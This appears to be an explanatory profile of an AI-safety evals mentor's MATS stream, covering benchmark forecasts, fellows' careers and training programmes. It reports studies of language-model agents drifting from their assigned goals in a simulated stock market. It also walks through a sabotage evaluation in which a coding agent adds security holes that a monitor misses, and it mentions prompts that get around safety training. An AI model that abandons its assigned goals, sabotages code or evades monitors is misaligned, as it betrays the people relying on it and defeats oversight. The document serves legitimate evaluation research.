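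Models have since scored well above 84%, but those scores are hard to interpret. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could recall details of some problems or their official solutions, probably from training data. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. By September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% in Vals AI's minimal set-up, and Vals AI had archived the benchmark as saturated. The fellows' low forecast was that models would reach 90% in January 2028. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the company's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

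Cybench is saturated too, and Anthropic no longer considers it informative about its best models. RE-Bench has lasted longer. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported a score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, still well below the 1.67 that the fellows took as the highest achievable average.

The forecasts were useful despite their errors, because the fellows published exact numbers with dates, explained how they got them and said which way they were likely to be wrong. But anyone who relied on the low forecasts for safety planning would have seen the abilities arrive at least several months earlier than expected.

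### Measuring goal drift

In their project in Hobbhahn's stream, Rauno Arike and Elizabeth Donoway studied agents' propensities rather than their capabilities. With Henning Bartsch and Hobbhahn, they published *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* in May 2025. They define goal drift as an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. For example, a coding agent allowed to change only certain files might gradually start editing others.

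The researchers tested for goal drift in a simulated stock market. The agent managed a fund, and its system prompt (its starting instructions) gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. One group of stocks suited that goal and another suited a competing goal, such as maximising profit. The researchers could therefore measure drift by what the agent bought and sold, without relying on what it said about its aims.

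In one experiment, the agent received news stories and emails that favoured the competing goal but never directly told it to switch goals. An email might argue that higher profits would help pension funds. In another, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit as a means to its real goal until the fund reached a certain size, then switch back. This tested for an early sign of a more serious failure, in which an AI system comes to treat a means such as money or power as an end in itself.

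The score for drift through action measures how much less of its budget the agent invested in the right stocks than it did in a baseline run without pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The score for drift through inaction measures how much more of the final portfolio is still in stocks the agent should have sold, compared with the same baseline. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and an improvement over the baseline counts as 0.

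Under pressure, all four models drifted when the system prompt only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a few sentences that told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal removed nearly all the drift. With the shorter prompt and the profit goal, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most, both scoring above 0.9. This result is hard to interpret because a fund manager who considers stakeholders' concerns may be showing good judgement. The results with the stricter prompt are better evidence of drift.

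Switching back from a temporary goal was harder, even with the stricter prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old stocks. All the models drifted more through inaction than through action.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause. The length of the history mattered little, since agents drifted much less when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length. They suspected that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour, so they replaced the agents' past messages with random strings. Drift scores rose as the number of these messages grew, but the researchers called this only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.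 The test is also flawed because an agent that copies gibberish can't trade and automatically gets the maximum score, whether or not it has any attachment to its old goal.

In a final experiment, the researchers had models continue from each other's histories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted through action for the first time when it took over from GPT-4o mini, though few differences between individual scores were statistically significant.

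That minor result became the main finding of a follow-up study, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same stock market. Under pressure alone, with a strict prompt, they showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But several drifted when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the hardest version, which involved switching goals. The other models usually put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones, the same weakness Arike and colleagues had found.

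Inherited drift matters in practice because agents increasingly take over work that other agents have begun. The finding also supports the decision by Arike and colleagues to publish a technical report instead of a benchmark. They had warned that their simulated stock market was too easy for comparing future models, and this proved true of its original form. The evidence on inherited drift is still narrow. The main takeover test under pressure used a single GPT-4o mini run, and when Menon and colleagues tried a simulated emergency room, they found that the effect depended heavily on the setting.

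*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) extended the work on goal drift to realistic programming tasks, where agents had to build features while obeying a constraint in their system prompt. Whether they obeyed it depended on how well it fitted the model's values, on outside pressure, and on the length of the history. The influence of the model's values may explain why agents in the stock market gave up profit for lower emissions more readily than the reverse. Arike and colleagues had noticed this difference but couldn't tell whether it came from the models' preferences or from the wording of the messages.

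## His advice to newcomers, and where his fellows went

Hobbhahn can take only a few fellows at a time, but his advice is public, and most of it is in Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* (January 2024). He led the work and wrote the first draft, with feedback from four colleagues and participants in an evals hackathon.

The main skill in the guide is getting a language model to do specific things. This starts with writing good prompts, including ones that get around a model's safety training. It extends to fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, and to building the software that turns a model into an agent. The guide recommends spending a lot of time playing with models, because Apollo's staff found much of what they learned this way hard to write down or pass on.

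Evaluators also need to know how to program, and to look for other explanations of a result and test them. The guide suggests learning this by doing research under someone more experienced, for example in a thesis project, at MATS or perhaps in a doctorate. But it treats all these skills as helpful rather than required, and encourages people to start before they have mastered them.

### Measure something, then find out what is wrong with it

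The guide's recipe for people who want to start straight away is to pick a property that interests them, play with a model until they find a crude way to measure it, turn that into a proper test, then look for weaknesses and fix them until the test is sound.

Suppose a newcomer wants to know whether a model gives in to users who wrongly correct it. They might ask it ten questions, reply "I think that's wrong" to each right answer, and see it back down four times. A proper test might use 300 questions and a fixed set of objections. But the model may have been guessing, in which case changing its answer is reasonable, so the newcomer could keep only the questions it gets right in ten separate attempts. They could also object to some wrong answers, to see whether the model gives in to any objection or responds to good corrections.

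The alternative is to study general skills first, through tutorials on prompting, fine-tuning and agents. The guide suggests this for people who are very new to programming or prefer to learn that way. In a comment under his own name, Hobbhahn strongly recommends a hands-on project instead. He thinks it is the fastest way to get good at evals, and that it shows people which skills they lack and whether they enjoy the work. Someone who gets stuck can go back to the tutorials.

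This is sensible advice, since a newcomer loses a few weeks to a failed project but still learns something from it. As the guide acknowledges, though, it works better for people with a mentor. A beginner working alone may not notice that a test measures the wrong thing. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* raises the concern that people forget how hard it is to make a good eval because starting one is unusually easy. It expects a few evals to be far more valuable than the rest, as in most of science. The guide partly supports this view, since it allows that the most important evidence may come from a few experiments that took months of thought.

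### The call for resources

In late 2024, Hobbhahn asked in a LessWrong post, *Which evals resources would be good?*, what would help more people enter the evals field. He proposed copying what the researcher Neel Nanda had done for mechanistic interpretability, which was to publish tutorials, lists of open problems and recordings of himself at work. Hobbhahn had once spent a few days replicating one of Nanda's results just because it intrigued him, and he wanted evals to attract people in the same way.

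He estimated that $50,000 to $100,000 would be enough for the first year. Most of it would go to grants of $5,000 to $15,000, each paying someone to work full-time on materials for a few months. He offered to distribute the money without taking a share.

His list of missing resources included:

- a long list of open problems, some of them ready for beginners
- more worked examples for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free software for running evals
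- a detailed playbook on building evals
- demonstrations that would show ordinary people what agents can already do
- recordings of professionals building an eval or reading its results
- talks on the most important papers, a Slack group, and workshops at large conferences.

The commenters mostly asked for practical help. One, whose start-up designs evals, didn't have the staff to build a good agent to test them on and wanted someone to release a better one. Another, who knew little about evals, asked for a short overview and two lists of projects, one for beginners and one for people ready to do useful research. This commenter also wanted software with sensible default settings, and suspected that good tools had done a lot to make interpretability popular.

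Hobbhahn built the list of open problems. More than 20 experts contributed over 100 suggestions in four months, according to its announcement, *100 concrete projects and open problems in evals*. Apollo Research adopted the Inspect software in November 2024 and said it would contribute features and possibly example evals for agents. The UK institute started a Slack group for Inspect users, and Hobbhahn planned to see how that went before starting a more general one. He had begun the playbook himself but had no time for the details, which he thought held almost all the value. It is unclear whether anyone finished it, or whether he raised the money.

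### One entry from the list

Most entries in *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals* have a difficulty rating and a time estimate. The quickest projects take a few days. One of these, rated simple, is to turn questions about what a model would do into small agent tasks and check whether the model acts as it answered. The longest projects, such as running a "village" of agents that work together in public, may take 18 months. A group called Sage had already taken on the village project.

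The project Hobbhahn recommends to job-seekers is to choose one capability from an AI company's safety framework and build a test for it. These frameworks describe the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, but many do so only in general terms and specify no tests. Hobbhahn rates the project as hard, with a first version taking about a week and a serious one several months. He calls it "potentially the fastest way to demonstrate competence in evals".

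Suppose a framework requires new safeguards once a model can sabotage software unnoticed. According to the list, the evaluator should begin with a threat model, a short account of how the harm would happen. In this case, a coding agent might fix ordinary bugs for a company while adding a security hole that an automated monitor fails to spot.

Next the evaluator decides exactly what to measure, such as how often the agent fixes the bug and adds a working security hole that the monitor misses. According to another entry on the list, a similar set-up could use SWE-bench problems, but the fixes are usually short, which may leave the agent little room to hide anything.

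Suppose that when the evaluator runs the test, the agent adds a working hole in 80 of 200 runs and the monitor catches 60. The agent has succeeded in adding an undetected hole in 10% of all runs, but the monitor has missed 25% of the holes. The 25% is the better guide to future risk, because a more capable agent would produce more working holes. The evaluator also needs runs in which the agent does nothing wrong, since a useless monitor that flags everything would catch every hole.

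Finally, the evaluator has to argue what result would mean the model had crossed the company's threshold. A low score proves little if the elicitation was weak. Because the evaluator told the agent to commit sabotage, the evaluation tests whether the model is capable of sabotage rather than whether it is inclined to it.

The project tests competence well because it requires judgement about risk as well as programming, and an employer can inspect the result. It is less suitable as a first project. For beginners, the list suggests taking a published benchmark, reading its questions closely, and fixing what is wrong with them. For details, it refers them to a 2024 post by Dev and colleagues, which came out of Dev's time in Hobbhahn's stream.

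Other fellows' work also provided project ideas for newcomers. One entry is to fix the flaws that Højmark and colleagues found in DeepMind's milestone method, or to find a stronger proof that no such method can work. Another is to repeat the 2025 forecasts on more benchmarks and work out how to include reasoning models. Hobbhahn also reports there that one of his MATS teams tried to predict agents' success from the probability a model assigns to a correct solution. This worked fairly well for a benchmark's overall score but failed for individual tasks. Researchers seldom publish such failures, and knowing about them can save a newcomer weeks.

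### What he thinks of training programmes

Hobbhahn attended both MATS and AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that MATS had affected him more and produced better projects, but he estimated that the Camp cost about a fiftieth as much and thought it clearly worth continuing. He recommended the Camp for people who want to find out whether the field suits them. He thought MATS and ARENA, a technical skills course, were aimed at more experienced people who are already fairly sure that it does. He said that this was his personal opinion and that he had done no research on it.

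In the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*, he also says he learned many of the foundations for his current work in Tübingen. He remembers going to "all the different talks, seminars, etc." and having easy access to professors and other researchers.

His preference for practical work has some support from employers. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and recommended, among other things, giving trainees access to production codebases, the large programs that companies run. A fellowship project rarely offers this. In an earlier MATS survey, one former fellow said they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job.

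### Where his fellows went

Axel Højmark has the clearest link to Hobbhahn. The 2024 paper on agents' success rates lists Højmark as independent, and the forecasting paper of February 2025 gives his affiliation as "MATS & Apollo Research". A later Apollo job advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, names him as a member of the evals team, which Hobbhahn managed.

Govind Pimpale worked on both papers, and a bibliography, *Govind Pimpale*, also lists a May 2025 paper on language models' ability to recognise when they are being tested. He then went instead to a start-up that built environments for reinforcement learning, the simulated tasks in which developers train agents. He now works on AI policy at a think tank, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Govind Pimpale*. AI Frontiers' *Govind Pimpale* lists his June 2026 article on how a large lead in AI could endanger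 nuclear deterrence.

Sunishchal Dev stayed involved in evals at least until the list of open problems came out. He contributed two projects on benchmark quality and safety scores and offered to mentor people who wanted to build a public leaderboard of safety tests. It is less clear where Arjun Panickssery, Rauno Arike and Elizabeth Donoway went after their projects. Simon Storf and Rich Barton-Cooper were still publishing with the stream in 2026, so it is too early to judge their careers.

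None of the former fellows featured on the MATS home page had Hobbhahn as a mentor. Evan Hubinger mentored at least four of them, including Hobbhahn himself. But those fellows took part in 2022 and 2023, before Hobbhahn had a stream, and have had longer to establish themselves.

Højmark's job is the best evidence that the stream can lead directly to work in evals. Hobbhahn and Jérémy Scheurer had supervised his projects for months, so Apollo knew far more about him than it could have learned from an interview. The fellowship may therefore have worked mainly as a long job trial, which revealed his ability more than it created it. Apollo has also hired people from MATS it did not know this well. Teun van der Weij took part in the winter of 2023–24, before Hobbhahn's first known stream, and now works at Apollo and mentors fellows himself, according to MATS's *Teun van der Weij*.

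### How much the MATS figures show

The evidence on Hobbhahn's fellows covers only a few careers. MATS said in 2025 that 80% of fellows who finished before that year were working in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. These figures cover every stream, so they can't show whether his fellows did better or worse than others.

In an earlier MATS survey, from 2024, 72 former fellows replied, 46% of those in the first four cohorts. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, including 29% who were doing so independently rather than for an employer. The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were working on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them were. People who have left the field are probably less likely to answer.

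Even an accurate figure would need a comparison group. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done without the program, allowing more than one answer. Of those fellows, 24% said they might have done alignment research alone, 13% alignment research with a mentor, and 21% a job at a technology company outside the field. Some would therefore have reached AI safety anyway. MATS's Ryan Kidd has argued that the alternatives were often poor, and that many of the people MATS rejects are skilled but can't find anything better. He also said that an analysis by a capable outside team would be better than an internal one. Such a team could compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

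MATS also made offers to only about 120 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for the summer of 2026, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026). But in three earlier cohorts, applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows. The rest could reflect mentoring, but also motivation, luck and the choice of project.

Fellows' own accounts suggest that mentors matter for several reasons. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a 2025 survey with 123 respondents. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. However, successful fellows were more likely to reply, according to the analysis. Because Hobbhahn heads a well-known evals company, a reference from him is presumably worth a lot, regardless of what he taught.

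In the 2024 survey, 72% of former fellows said mentorship was a significant or the most valuable part of the programme, and 82% said the same of their peers. The most helpful mentors were those with more experience and time. Hobbhahn's frequent calls and daily messages fit that description, but his fellows also had help from Scheurer on the 2024 and forecasting projects, and from MATS's research managers. He also wasn't the only influence drawing people into evals, because MATS deliberately increased the share of evals research in its winter 2025 cohort.

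### Can the field grow too fast?

All these figures measure success on the assumption that having more people in AI safety is good. In May 2023, MATS responded to critics who thought programmes like it were expanding the field too quickly.

One concern was that there would not be enough jobs. MATS replied that former fellows were starting organisations that hired others, and gave Apollo as an example. Højmark's later job at Apollo supports this, though one hire is small compared with the number of people MATS trains. In 2026, MATS began running three cohorts a year instead of two and added a track for people who want to found organisations. Hobbhahn has similarly argued for new organisations. He thinks most people should not start one, but that the community gives too little support to those who should, especially if the field needs to grow well beyond a few hundred people.

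Critics also feared that MATS would train people who went on to make AI more capable. MATS replied that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway, and that one typical safety researcher was worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers. It defended this ratio only briefly, saying that most capabilities researchers do pointless work such as image generation and that safety has more easy problems left to solve. In the 2024 survey, 1.4% of respondents were working on capabilities, or about 4% including late replies, but people in those jobs may have been less willing to answer. The categories are also hard to separate, because developers can make agents either safer or simply more capable with reinforcement learning environments like those Pimpale's start-up built.

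The remaining concern was that newcomers would adopt their mentors' views without examining them. MATS said it encouraged fellows to own their projects, that fellows spent far more time with peers than with mentors, and that several had changed mentors when their interests diverged. It told fellows to "download but don't defer". Following that advice is harder in Hobbhahn's stream now than in 2024, because every fellow works on his agenda and he accepts only people who already find it interesting.
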